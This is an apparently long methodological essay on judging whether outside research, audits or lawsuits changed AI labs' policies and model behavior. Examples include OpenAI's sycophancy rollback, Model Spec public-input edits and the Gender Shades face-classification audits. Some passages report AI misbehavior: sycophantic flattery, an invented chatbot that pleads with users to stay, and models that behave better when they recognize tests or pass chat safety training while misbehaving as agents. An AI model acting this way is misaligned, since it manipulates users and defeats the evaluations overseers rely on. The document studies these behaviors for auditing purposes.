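The other remedies also fit the incident closely. OpenAI had released the April update despite its testers' unease, and it now committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good" (an A/B test compares two versions on live users). It had not announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it now promised to announce subtle updates too. A paper on sycophancy in language models might recommend new tests but is very unlikely to recommend better release notes.

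The admission about missing tests is fairly credible because it makes OpenAI look worse. A company protecting its reputation would rather claim a problem surprised it than admit that it had discussed the risk, written a rule against it and never tested for it. The missing citation is weaker evidence that outside research had no influence. OpenAI had a reason to leave out earlier outside warnings, since they would have made the failure look more avoidable, and many of its researchers had probably read the work on sycophancy.

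All of this counts against the claim that earlier research had changed how OpenAI decided on launches before April 25, but the research may still have influenced what OpenAI did afterwards. A team that has to build sycophancy tests quickly may well start from published ones, in which case the incident caused the change and the research influenced its form. OpenAI did not describe the new tests in the postmortem, so readers cannot tell from it whether this happened, though journalists have also reported on the update from inside the company.

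### A document that maps inputs to edits

OpenAI came much closer to the top row of the table on August 27, 2025, when it published *Collective alignment*, a report on public input to its Model Spec. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. They did not read or edit the specification itself.

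OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the specification. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed edits in two ways. In one, a reasoning model drafted edits and kept those that brought the specification's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher drafted edits after reading the responses, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred some and set others aside.

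One adopted edit concerns political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the report, reproduces the old and new wording. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text keeps that condition but allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on any topic, including a specific politician or party. A reader of the old text might have wondered whether an essay attacking one senator counted as "general", but the new text makes clear that focusing on one politician doesn't rule an essay out.

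OpenAI declined to make two changes that many participants wanted. It rejected political content tailored to individuals because of the risk of targeting people on a large scale. It agreed in principle with allowing erotica for consenting adults but put it off until it had done more work on safeguards.

The report is more convincing because it includes popular requests that OpenAI turned down. The company would have had little reason to publicize them if it had wanted the survey only to justify edits it had already chosen. OpenAI also published the report 16 days before the new specification, so readers could check the specification against it. The specification came out on September 12, and OpenAI credited several improvements in it to public input.

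The report is still a self-report, and OpenAI might have made some of the adopted edits anyway, since reviewers weighed the proposals alongside "product or behavior changes already in flight". OpenAI also did not show participants the final wording to check that it matched what they meant. An edit to the specification does not establish that the model changed, either. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that its production models did "not yet fully reflect the Model Spec."

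OpenAI has usually given much vaguer credit. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) introduced the February version as "based on external feedback and our continued research". Elsewhere OpenAI has written that the specification evolved as the company learned from "public feedback on model behaviors and the Model Spec". Both statements may be true, but a reader cannot connect any piece of feedback with any sentence in the specification, so they provide about as much evidence of influence as thanks to unnamed experts.

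### Google DeepMind on manipulation

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and when it requires extra safeguards. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the addition "builds on and operationalizes" the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people.

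This belongs just below the top row because it connects a specific change to a specific line of research without naming a particular study or finding. Google DeepMind certainly knew of its own research, but "builds on" would also be accurate if the company had decided to cover manipulation for another reason and then used the research to write the threshold. In that case, the research influenced the form of the change but did not prompt it.

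Regulation could also explain why Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation." The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published two months earlier, requires signatories to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has posted a developer's safety framework with the same four categories. The phrase is therefore poor evidence that the addition came from Google DeepMind's own studies.

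Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion and manipulation before release, and would rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring after release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had access to the same published research on AI persuasion but made opposite decisions in the same year, so that research alone cannot explain why Google DeepMind added the threshold.

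### The American Psychological Association and the under-18 rules

On December 18, 2025, OpenAI updated its Model Spec with principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) that it had "previewed" the principles with outside experts, including the American Psychological Association, which had "reviewed an early draft" and "offered important insights for the long term".

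Naming the APA is slightly better than thanking unnamed experts, because a reporter can ask the APA what it told OpenAI. But OpenAI didn't attribute any edit to the APA's comments, and it described its approach as "grounded in developmental science" without citing a study. The word "draft" also matters, because if OpenAI had already written one, the review could have changed the content of the rules but probably not the decision to write them. To show that it changed the content, one would need to compare the draft with the published text.

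eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* also gave the APA more credit. It reported that OpenAI developed the guidelines "in collaboration with" the APA, which suggests a much larger role than reviewing a draft. The same article lists other pressures on OpenAI, including lawmakers and lawsuits over suicide and psychosis.

Later events could mislead an investigator further. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), published on August 6, announced much broader work with the association (APA). Twelve days later, OpenAI updated the Model Spec again and clarified how the model should handle relationships with teenagers. The announcement does not show who shaped the December rules, which were already more than seven months old. It is also weak evidence that the APA shaped the August update, because OpenAI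 did not credit the APA in its notes on that update.

### Comparing dated versions

An investigator can check a lab's edits without relying on the lab's description of them. OpenAI, for example, keeps every version of the Model Spec released since February 12, 2025 in a public repository. The simplest method is to compare the last version before the study came out with the first one after it, using a program that marks every word added or removed. The investigator can then check whether the new passages match what the study recommended, and whether the lab changed things the study never mentioned.

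Comparisons should use consecutive versions of a specification, because a longer gap can obscure when and why the wording changed. In the February version, OpenAI wrote that the specification includes "platform-level rules". In the version of October 27, OpenAI (2025) wrote "root-level rules" in the same sentence. The change dates from September 12, when OpenAI renamed its top level of authority and placed it above system messages, which had previously had the same authority. Someone who compared only the February and October versions, which are more than eight months apart, might wrongly connect the new word with the guidance on mental health that OpenAI added in October.

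Comparing versions also reveals changes that labs barely announce. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 edition, notes that it is the only version the company published without a press release. Google DeepMind described it in a passage added to a September 2025 post. A lab could just as easily insert a citation into an old explanation, so investigators should save dated copies of announcements as well as specifications.

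In the October 27 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Its examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. These subjects overlap with what OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab measured, but OpenAI named no study in its notes on the section. OpenAI had also already used the term "emotional reliance" in its May postmortem, so its use in October is not evidence that outside research influenced the section.

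### Shared wording and shared mistakes

A shared topic is weak evidence of influence because the lab would probably have covered it anyway. Suppose 90% of labs that had learned from a study of companion chatbots would mention loneliness in their rules, and 60% of other labs would too. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

Suppose the university team in the invented case had coined the term "farewell friction" for the chatbot's pleading, and the term appears in the lab's specification. Most labs that used the study would not adopt its jargon, so the chance of adoption might be only 10%. But the chance that a lab would invent the same phrase independently might be 0.1%. The ratio is 100, far higher than in any row of the first table, so an unusual enough term can be stronger evidence than an explicit citation. These figures are also invented, but the ratio stays large as long as coincidence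 is very unlikely.

Shared mistakes are also evidence of copying, and often stronger evidence, because people working independently have no reason to make the same mistake. Mapmakers have caught copiers by drawing streets that do not exist.

Some published AI datasets contain accidental markers of this kind. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria for judging chatbot responses, collected from participants in OpenAI's public-input study, and left the participants' errors in the raw version. One criterion, for a question about marriage in rural Senegal, reads "Present polygyny as a positive of negative". If another lab's system card listed a test criterion with exactly those words, the lab almost certainly took it from this dataset. A common mistake is much weaker evidence. OpenAI misspelled "overridden" as "overriden" in the February 2025 Model Spec,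 but many people who have never read the Spec make the same mistake.

Shared wording doesn't show who borrowed from whom. Hitzig and colleagues explain that the prompts in the public-input study grew out of headings in the February 2025 Model Spec, such as "Uphold fairness" and "Avoid overstepping". Someone who found these phrases in both the study and the September specification might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had taken them from the study. The earliest dated use of a phrase usually shows which document had it first, unless it came to both from a third document, as may have happened with "harmful manipulation".

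Labs can also legitimately borrow without giving credit, for example by copying whole passages from the Model Spec, which OpenAI dedicated to the public domain. Even when the borrowing is certain, it may have had little effect. A lab that copies a study's test items into its system card may have looked at the scores and released the model unchanged.

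## Measured change in model behavior

To find out whether a model behaves differently, someone has to test it before and after the change. Good tests can show that a chatbot pleads less, for example, but not whether its developers acted on a study, on complaints or on a lawyer's advice. Finding the cause takes extra measurements.

### How a before-and-after audit works

Suppose a university team found in March that in 20% of goodbyes, a lab's chatbot pleaded with users to stay. An auditor wants to know whether the lab's June update reduced that rate.

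The auditor first sends both versions the same goodbyes. If the June test used new ones, the rate could fall merely because they were easier. For example, a user who says she is late for work gives the chatbot less of an opening to keep her talking than one who says she is bored.

The scoring rules have to stay fixed too. Before looking at any answers, the auditor writes down what counts as pleading, such as "stay a little longer" but not "talk soon", and how to score refusals and empty replies. They also record which model version gave each answer, ideally by testing dated snapshots.

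Then the auditor repeats the test, because a language model's output is partly random and the model may plead in one run but not in the next, even when the message is the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be about zero, so any difference that appears is noise. If two runs of the March version differ by three points, a three-point fall between March and June is very little evidence that the model's behavior changed.

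To learn anything about what caused a change in behavior, the auditor also needs comparison companies, similar companies that the study did not target. If every chatbot on the market pleads less by June, the reason is probably something the whole industry shares, such as a new law or a better training method. The auditor has to measure the comparison companies both before and after the study comes out. The first measurement is easy to neglect because nobody knows yet that there will be a second audit.

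### The Gender Shades audits

The best-known attempt to measure whether an audit changed companies' products involved face-classification software rather than chatbots. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose program is called Face++ (*Gender Shades*, 2018). They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set, compared with 4.4% of an older set released by the US government.

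All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8% and 34.7%. None was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

On December 19, 2017, the researchers privately sent the paper to the three companies, with the company names removed. The New York Times named the companies on February 9, 2018, and the researchers presented the paper at a conference on February 24. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, the day before the presentation. Microsoft took 189 days, until June 26, and Face++ took 190. *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology* (Corbett and Vanian, 2018) also dates Microsoft's announcement to June 26.

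For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested the three programs on the same portraits on August 21, 2018. They added Amazon, which was promoting its software to police, and Kairos, a small firm that had responded publicly to the first audit. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups (darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men).

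| Company | New version after notice | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 days | 34.7% | 16.97% | 34.4 points | 16.71 points |
| Microsoft | 189 days | 20.8% | 1.52% | 20.8 points | 1.52 points |
| Face++ | 190 days | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | not a target | unknown | 31.37% | unknown | 31.37 points |
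| Kairos | not a target | unknown | 22.5% | unknown | 22.5 points |

The behavior of all three targeted programs clearly changed. Even at IBM, where the improvement was smallest, the number of darker-skinned women misclassified fell from about 94 to 46 out of roughly 271, far too large a drop to attribute to chance. However, the auditors left out any face that a program failed to detect, so a program could have improved its score by ceasing to detect difficult faces.

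The evidence that the audit caused the change is more mixed. In their follow-up, Raji and Buolamwini counted both IBM and Microsoft as having referred to Gender Shades when they released their new versions. But Microsoft wrote in its announcement only that the update addressed "recent concerns", and named the project once, in a list of related links at the end. By the standards of the previous section, this is closer to a background citation than a stated reason. Microsoft had an unusually direct route to the findings, because Gebru had joined its New York research lab by the time the paper came out. The company credited a fairness expert from the same lab with helping the product team build better data.

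IBM denied that the paper had prompted its new model. In MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, said that his team had been working on the model for "roughly eight to nine months" and that it "isn't specifically a response to her paper". The same text appeared in February 2018 as the World Economic Forum's *AI facial recognition works better for white skin*. If Puri was right, the work began around May or June 2017, about six months before the researchers notified IBM, so the claim that their notice started it fails the hoop test.

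IBM had some incentive to say this, since a company looks better if it found the problem itself. But Puri also said that IBM had addressed the questions Buolamwini raised directly, "including her benchmark", so the study may still have influenced how IBM tested the new model or when it released it. Nothing comparable is known about Face++, which cut its error the most of the three companies but said less than the others, at least in English.

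### Two error rates for one program

IBM (2018) advertised "a nearly ten-fold decrease in error-rate" for its facial analysis. In its own test of the new version, IBM measured an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, which would be an almost exactly tenfold drop from the earlier 34.7%. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%, about five times IBM's figure and roughly half the earlier rate.

The two figures differ mainly because IBM counted only the answers to which its program gave a confidence score above 99%, while the auditors counted every answer.

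Suppose the program classifies 271 darker-skinned women and gets 46 wrong, an error rate of 17%. If only 200 of the answers clear the cut-off (an invented number) and 7 of those are wrong, the error rate is 3.5%. That calculation leaves out the other 71 women, 39 of whom the program misclassified. In the 2017 audit, IBM's scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so a strict cut-off would mostly have removed people from the group the program misclassified most often.

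A customer who uses the same cut-off may see few errors but also get no answer for many faces. The original 34.7% error rate included every answer and the later 3.46% did not, so comparing them doesn't show how much the system improved. IBM also used its own replica of the test set rather than the auditors' photographs. Microsoft's claims held up better. It announced that it had cut errors on darker-skinned people by a factor of up to 20, and the auditors found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by a factor of about 14.

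### What the comparison with Amazon and Kairos can show

The usual way to use a comparison company is to calculate a difference in differences:

effect = (targeted company after − targeted company before) − (comparison company after − comparison company before)

If pleading falls from 20% to 12% at the lab in the invented case, and from 18% to 15% at a rival that nobody studied, the estimated effect of the study is (12 − 20) − (15 − 18) = −5 points. Three points of the lab's eight-point fall match the general trend, and the other five need another explanation. This estimate is valid only if pleading would have changed by the same number of points at both companies without the study.

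For IBM and Amazon, using errors on darker-skinned women, the calculation is:

(16.97 − 34.7) − (31.37 − x) = x − 49.1

Here x is Amazon's error rate in May 2017, which nobody measured. If it was already 31.37%, the estimate is −17.7 points and all of IBM's improvement was beyond the trend. If it was 49.1%, Amazon improved as much as IBM did and the estimate is zero. If it was 25%, Amazon got worse and the estimate is −24.1 points. Nobody measured Kairos's error rate in May 2017 either, and Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they cannot draw conclusions about how fast the untargeted companies improved.

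We can still set a rough limit on how much Amazon's and Kairos's error fell. Random guessing would be wrong about half the time. If neither company ever did worse than that, Amazon's error can have fallen by at most 18.6 points and Kairos's by at most 27.5. Face++'s error fell by 30.4 points, more than either of theirs could have. Microsoft's fell by 19.3 points, which exceeds only Amazon's limit, and IBM's fell by 17.7, which exceeds neither. Microsoft's error started at only 20.8%, so it could not have fallen by more than Kairos's limit.

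Only a comparison at a single date remains. In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos had error rates on darker-skinned women similar to those of the targeted companies 15 months earlier. This is some evidence for the audit's influence, because it makes an industry-wide improvement unrelated to the audit less likely. But Amazon and Kairos may have been slower to fix the problem for other reasons. Kairos also responded publicly to the audit, so it may have changed its product too. If it did, its figures would understate the audit's effect.

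Amazon disputed the results. *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, a post by its cloud division, AWS, called the paper misleading. According to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*, Amazon also said the auditors had tested an "outdated version" and that it had made significant improvements the following November. Both sides could be right, since the auditors ran their test in August, before those improvements. Outsiders couldn't measure the effect of the November update without access to both versions. The date of testing has also mattered in other audits of face software. According to *Two-Face* (2021), a later audit, follow-up studies found disparities persisting after the first one and got different results at different times.

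### Improvement where the study pointed

A company can do well on a test by training on it. Raji and Buolamwini wrote that nobody had shared the portraits publicly or with any company between the two audits, but a company could still have tuned its program to these faces. The first page of *Gender Shades* invites readers to download the set, the portraits came from parliamentary websites, and IBM built a replica.

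The remedy is to test on faces the companies have not seen. For *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no one had publicly audited, on photographs of 80 celebrities in October 2019. They also tested tasks other than classifying gender, such as guessing a person's age to within eight years. The table gives the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served of the same four groups.

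| Company | Gap on gender, which earlier audits had covered | Gap on age, which they had not |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.47 points |
| Amazon | 0.50 points | 29.10 points |
| Clarifai | 19.10 points | 11.21 points |

Microsoft's tiny gap on gender suggests that it had done more than memorize the parliamentarians' faces, though celebrities' faces are common online and may have been in its training data. The gap on age is better evidence of why Microsoft improved. If its face software had simply been getting better every year, we would expect its age guesses to have become fairer too. We would expect improvement on the audited task alone if the audits were responsible, and Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only what auditors publicly test.

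The pattern is inconclusive. Nobody had measured the age gap earlier, so it may once have been larger. Guessing age is also harder, and Clarifai's gap is smaller partly because it guesses poorly for everyone, with an overall accuracy of 55%. Amazon's result is even harder to attribute to the publication of the follow-up audit, because the company dated its big improvement to November 2018, before the paper came out.

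Similarly, the 2018 figures show that error fell between the two audits by 17.7 to 30.4 points for darker-skinned women and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men. This difference is weaker evidence of a targeted fix than it appears, because the programs had been wrong about fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men to begin with and had almost no room to improve. An auditor testing whether an improvement was specific to the target should compare the target with something that also had room to improve.

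How strongly a specific change suggests that the study influenced the lab depends on the rival explanation. In the invented case, the chatbot might stop pleading but flatter users as much as ever. If that pattern has a 60% chance when the study influenced the lab and a 10% chance when the lab's models were just improving generally, the likelihood ratio is 6. If the rival explanation is that users had complained about the pleading, the pattern might have a 60% chance either way, and the ratio is 1. To distinguish the study's influence from that of the complaints, the auditor needs a detail that only the study contained. If the researchers had found the pleading to be worst in Spanish, while all the complaints came from English speakers, an especially large fall in Spanish would be evidence that the study influenced the lab.

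An improvement can also be too specific. If the chatbot stops pleading in reply to the researchers' published test messages but still pleads when someone rewords them, the lab has very probably trained on the study's materials. That is excellent evidence that the study influenced the lab, but it gives little reason to think users are better off.

### When the model changes under the same name

Auditors of face software had to keep up with a few releases a year. Raji and Buolamwini tested the new versions from all three audited companies in August 2018, just under two months after the last one came out. IBM's program can no longer be retested because the company left the market in June 2020. Language models change more often than face software did, and with less notice.

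*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was among the first papers to document changes in model behavior. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which kept the same product names, and described when and how the models were updated as "opaque". GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions.

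Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same problem. Kaplan describes a 2026 audit in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name in the API, the interface programmers use to send messages to a model. The provider can switch the model behind that name to an updated one without telling anyone. Between the two tests, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations reversed. In another 2026 study that Kaplan cites, Naser traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. Kaplan objects that none of these studies reports how small a change it could have detected. This omission matters most when an auditor reports no change.

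An auditor can avoid unannounced updates by testing dated snapshots of a model, but only until the lab retires them. So researchers who study a chatbot should keep the exact prompts, settings and full answers. A later auditor can then rescore the old version's answers by a new rule, which would be impossible with only a published rate such as "20%".

The API and the app also differ, because in the app the lab may add hidden instructions, a memory of earlier conversations, and features such as break reminders. Auditors generally prefer the API because they can send it thousands of messages automatically, but if the lab stopped the pleading by editing the app's instructions, they would find no change there. If the lab retrained the model, they should find a change in both, unless the app's instructions were already suppressing the behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own before-and-after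 figures, but outsiders can't rerun those tests.

A model's settings can hide a change in its behavior. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, making a varying share of it subtly harmful, and then asked them unrelated questions on topics such as accepting human oversight. One of the models can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved just like a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, it behaved worse as the share of harmful advice rose. An auditor who tested the March version of a chatbot with reasoning off and the June version with it on might therefore report an improvement that the lab never made. Kaplan studied only two small models and deliberately trained them on harmful advice, so it is unclear how large the effect would be in a commercial system, but testing with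 reasoning both on and off takes little extra work.

### How many prompts an audit needs

Suppose the auditor in the invented case wants to be able to detect a fall in pleading from 20% to 12%. The usual formula for the number of prompts per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For 20% and 12%:

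n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0064 ≈ 325

An auditor who sent only 100 prompts to each version would miss this drop about two-thirds of the time. A finding of no significant change would then provide almost no evidence that the lab had ignored the study.

Detecting smaller changes, or changes in rarer behaviors, takes many more prompts. A fall from 20% to 16% takes about 1,440 prompts per model version to detect. In a hypothetical example from Kaplan, a study reports a rise in misbehavior from 0.4% to 0.9%, which would take about 4,000 per version to detect reliably. Many of the behaviors that worry sociotechnical researchers are similarly rare. In OpenAI's study, for example, most signs of emotional involvement were rare among most users.

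The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but paraphrases are not. If the auditor writes six paraphrases of each goodbye, and the answers to them have a correlation of 0.5, the test needs 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.5 = 3.5 times as many prompts, or about 1,140 prompts covering 190 different goodbyes. Kaplan also used six paraphrases per question, and calculated error by treating each question, rather than each paraphrase, as the unit. Sending identical prompts to both model versions makes the comparison more precise, because pairing the answers removes the variation that comes from some goodbyes being harder than others.

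### Automated graders and models that recognize tests

Reading thousands of goodbyes is tedious, so auditors usually have another language model score them, and it makes mistakes. Suppose the grader catches 90% of replies that plead and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. A true rate of 20% is then measured as 22%, and a true rate of 12% as 15.2%. These errors make an eight-point fall look like 6.8 points and raise the number of prompts needed to detect it from 325 to about 510.

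A consistent grader therefore makes a real change look smaller but doesn't show a change where there is none. Kaplan similarly argues that a grader's biases cancel out if they are the same for both versions of the model, unless the grader can't detect any of the change. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from variability in the tested model rather than from the grader, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better grader would have.

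A change in the grader can look like a change in the chatbot. If the auditor's grader caught 90% of pleading in March, but its developer has since updated it and it catches only 60% in June, the measured rate falls from 22% to 16% even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The auditor can guard against this by rescoring the saved March answers with the June grader.

Models that recognize tests are harder to deal with. A model may behave better when a message looks like part of an evaluation, either because its training used similar messages or because it has worked out that it is being tested. Kaplan's questions were recognizably test-like. Answers to the most test-like ones shifted no less than answers to the others, but Kaplan does not claim to have ruled the problem out. Kaplan also summarizes a worrying precedent from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave a misbehaving model further safety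 training on chat-style prompts. The model then did well on chat tests but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent.

This error may not cancel out between versions the way a grader's biases do. According to research that Kaplan cites, larger models are better at recognizing tests. If the June chatbot runs on a larger model than the March one, part of the measured fall in pleading may be due to the June chatbot's greater ability to spot an auditor. To check for this, the auditor can include goodbyes from real conversations, used with permission and with their typos and changes of subject left in. If pleading has fallen in response to the tidy test messages but not the real ones, the auditor should not report that the chatbot has stopped doing it.

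## Whether the change would have happened anyway

An audit can show that a chatbot pleads less than it used to, but the lab might have fixed the pleading even if nobody had studied it. The but-for test addresses this possibility.

To apply the test, one imagines the world without the study, and the answer depends on what else one removes with it. Suppose a newspaper also ran a story about the pleading. If the reporter wrote it because of the study, the story must be removed too. If she had been collecting users' complaints on her own, the story stays, and it may have been enough to change the lab's behavior.

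The answer also depends on what counts as the change. Perhaps the lab stopped the pleading in June because of the study, but would otherwise have stopped it in December. The pleading would then have ended without the study, but not by June.

Nobody can observe what the lab would have done without the study, but its record on similar problems that no outsider studied is a reasonable substitute. If the lab had eight such problems and fixed six of them within a year (both numbers are invented), the chance that it would have fixed this one anyway is roughly 75%. This estimate is too low if researchers tend to pick the most glaring problems, which the lab was more likely to fix anyway, and too high if the lab mostly discloses the problems it fixed.

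### Rival causes and the traces they leave

The investigator should also look for signs of the other things that could have produced the change.

| Rival cause | What we would expect to find if it produced the change |
|---|---|
| User backlash | Complaints or cancellations jump just before the change, and the lab fixes or withdraws the thing users complained about, often within days. |
| Lawsuit | A dated complaint is on file at a court. The change covers the same people and harms, often with new warnings or age checks. |
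| Regulator or legislature | A letter, bill or compliance deadline precedes the change. The lab uses the legal definitions and may make the change only where the law applies. |
| Journalism | A reporter has a dated request for comment, and the lab fixes the published example shortly before or after the story runs. |
| The lab's own metrics | Work starts before any outside event, and the lab explains it with figures only it could have, such as how many users return each week. |
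| Competitor | A rival makes a similar change first, and the lab follows with a similar feature or promise. |
| Next generation of models | Many behaviors improve at once, including at labs nobody criticized, while older models stay as they were. |

OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update, which began three days after the release, fits the first row almost perfectly. Most cases fit less neatly, and some of these traces are much easier to look up than others. Lawsuits are usually on the public record, so finding none is good evidence that nobody had sued, though a lawyer may have sent a private demand letter. The lab's own metrics are the hardest to check. If they showed that pleading drove users away, the lab would have a commercial reason to stop it, and might still cite the study when it did.

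Before counting a lawsuit or a news story as a rival cause, the investigator should check whether it refers to the study. If the plaintiffs' lawyers built their case on the study's findings, the lawsuit is one of the ways the study influenced the lab, because without the study there would have been no lawsuit, or a weaker one.

### When a lab and outsiders find the same failure

The alternative explanation that looks most like the study's influence is that the lab found the problem itself. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that it is normal in science for two or more people to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 such cases. He thought they occur because, once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people care about a problem, somebody will solve it, and who solves it matters less than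 we think.

AI labs and outside researchers test the same chatbots with similar methods, read the same papers, and hear from the same unhappy users. So when both have studied a failure, reaching the same conclusion is weak evidence that one learned it from the other.

Merton also thought that many discoveries credited to one person were really multiples, because others who were close to the answer gave up when they read that someone else had found it. This could easily happen at a lab. If a team is halfway through its own study of pleading and drops it when the university's paper comes out, the lab will probably cite the university, and the outside study will look indispensable even though the lab would have had the same finding a few months later without it.

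Suppose that without the study, the lab's staff would have taken six months on average to find and fix the problem, with the same chance of doing so each month. The formula from the section on timing then gives a chance of 1 − e^(−12/6), or about 86%, that they would have fixed it within a year of the study's publication, and 1 − e^(−1/6), or about 15%, that they would have fixed it within a month. If the lab fixed the problem a month after publication, the study probably brought the fix forward, but the staff would probably have fixed the problem that year anyway. These figures are invented, and a lab that is good at finding problems may be slow to fix them, in which case the study could have brought the fix forward by much more.

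A lab that wants to avoid looking negligent has an incentive to claim it had already found the problem. IBM made such a claim when it said its new face-analysis model was in development months before the *Gender Shades* audit reached the company. The claim may well be true, and researchers have the opposite incentive, to believe that nothing would have happened without them.

### Several causes that were each enough

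The but-for test gives a strange answer when a change is overdetermined, meaning that more than one set of causes was enough to produce it. Suppose the invented lab will stop its chatbot's pleading if someone sues over it, or if there is both a study and critical press coverage. Management dismisses a study alone as academic and a news story alone as anecdotal. All three happen, the reporter has not relied on the study, and the lab stops the pleading. The test implies that none of the three caused the change, because the lab would still have stopped if any one of them had not happened.

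Without the lawsuit, the study and the press coverage would still have been enough to cause the change, and if either of those had been missing, the lawsuit would have been enough. None of the three passes the test, so we would have to conclude that none of them caused the change, although together they clearly did.

Lawyers have long known this problem from cases in which two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The legal scholar Richard Wright's solution is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and together were enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without it. In the example, the lawsuit passes because it was enough by itself. The study and the press coverage both pass because they were enough together, but neither was enough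 alone.

Wright reports in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021) that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly do when they learn of it, though he is judging the reception of his own idea. Fumerton and Kress, in *Causation and the Law* (2001), called his analysis of causation the most successful and influential recent work in the area, but found its key concepts, necessity and sufficiency, ambiguous.

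Suppose a lab's staff book a launch meeting before every update and never otherwise. An update follows every booking, so in one sense the booking is sufficient for the update, but it doesn't cause the update. We can exclude the booking by requiring that the set be *causally* sufficient, but then the definition of a cause relies on the idea it was supposed to explain.

A more practical difficulty for people investigating labs is establishing the order of events. If the lab made its decision on the day the lawsuit arrived, and the newspaper story ran a week later, then the study and the story were not yet both in place, and only the lawsuit was a cause. Investigators need the date of the decision to know this, and that date is usually private. The NESS test also doesn't show how much each cause mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the law's inquiry as having two stages,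 "cause-in-fact" and "proximate cause", and NESS addresses only the first.

### Contribution analysis

John Mayne developed contribution analysis while working for Canada's federal audit office. He thought that when a government program operates alongside many other influences, evaluators should usually ask whether it is reasonable to conclude that the program contributed to a result, rather than try to prove that it was solely responsible.

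The evaluator sets out how the program was supposed to produce the result, collects evidence on each step, and considers what else could have produced it. They then write a "contribution story", gather more evidence where it is weak, and revise it. For a study meant to change a lab's behavior, the steps would be the five links from finding to changed behavior. In the example with three causes, an evaluator who found evidence for every link would conclude that the study contributed, along with the press coverage and the lawsuit.

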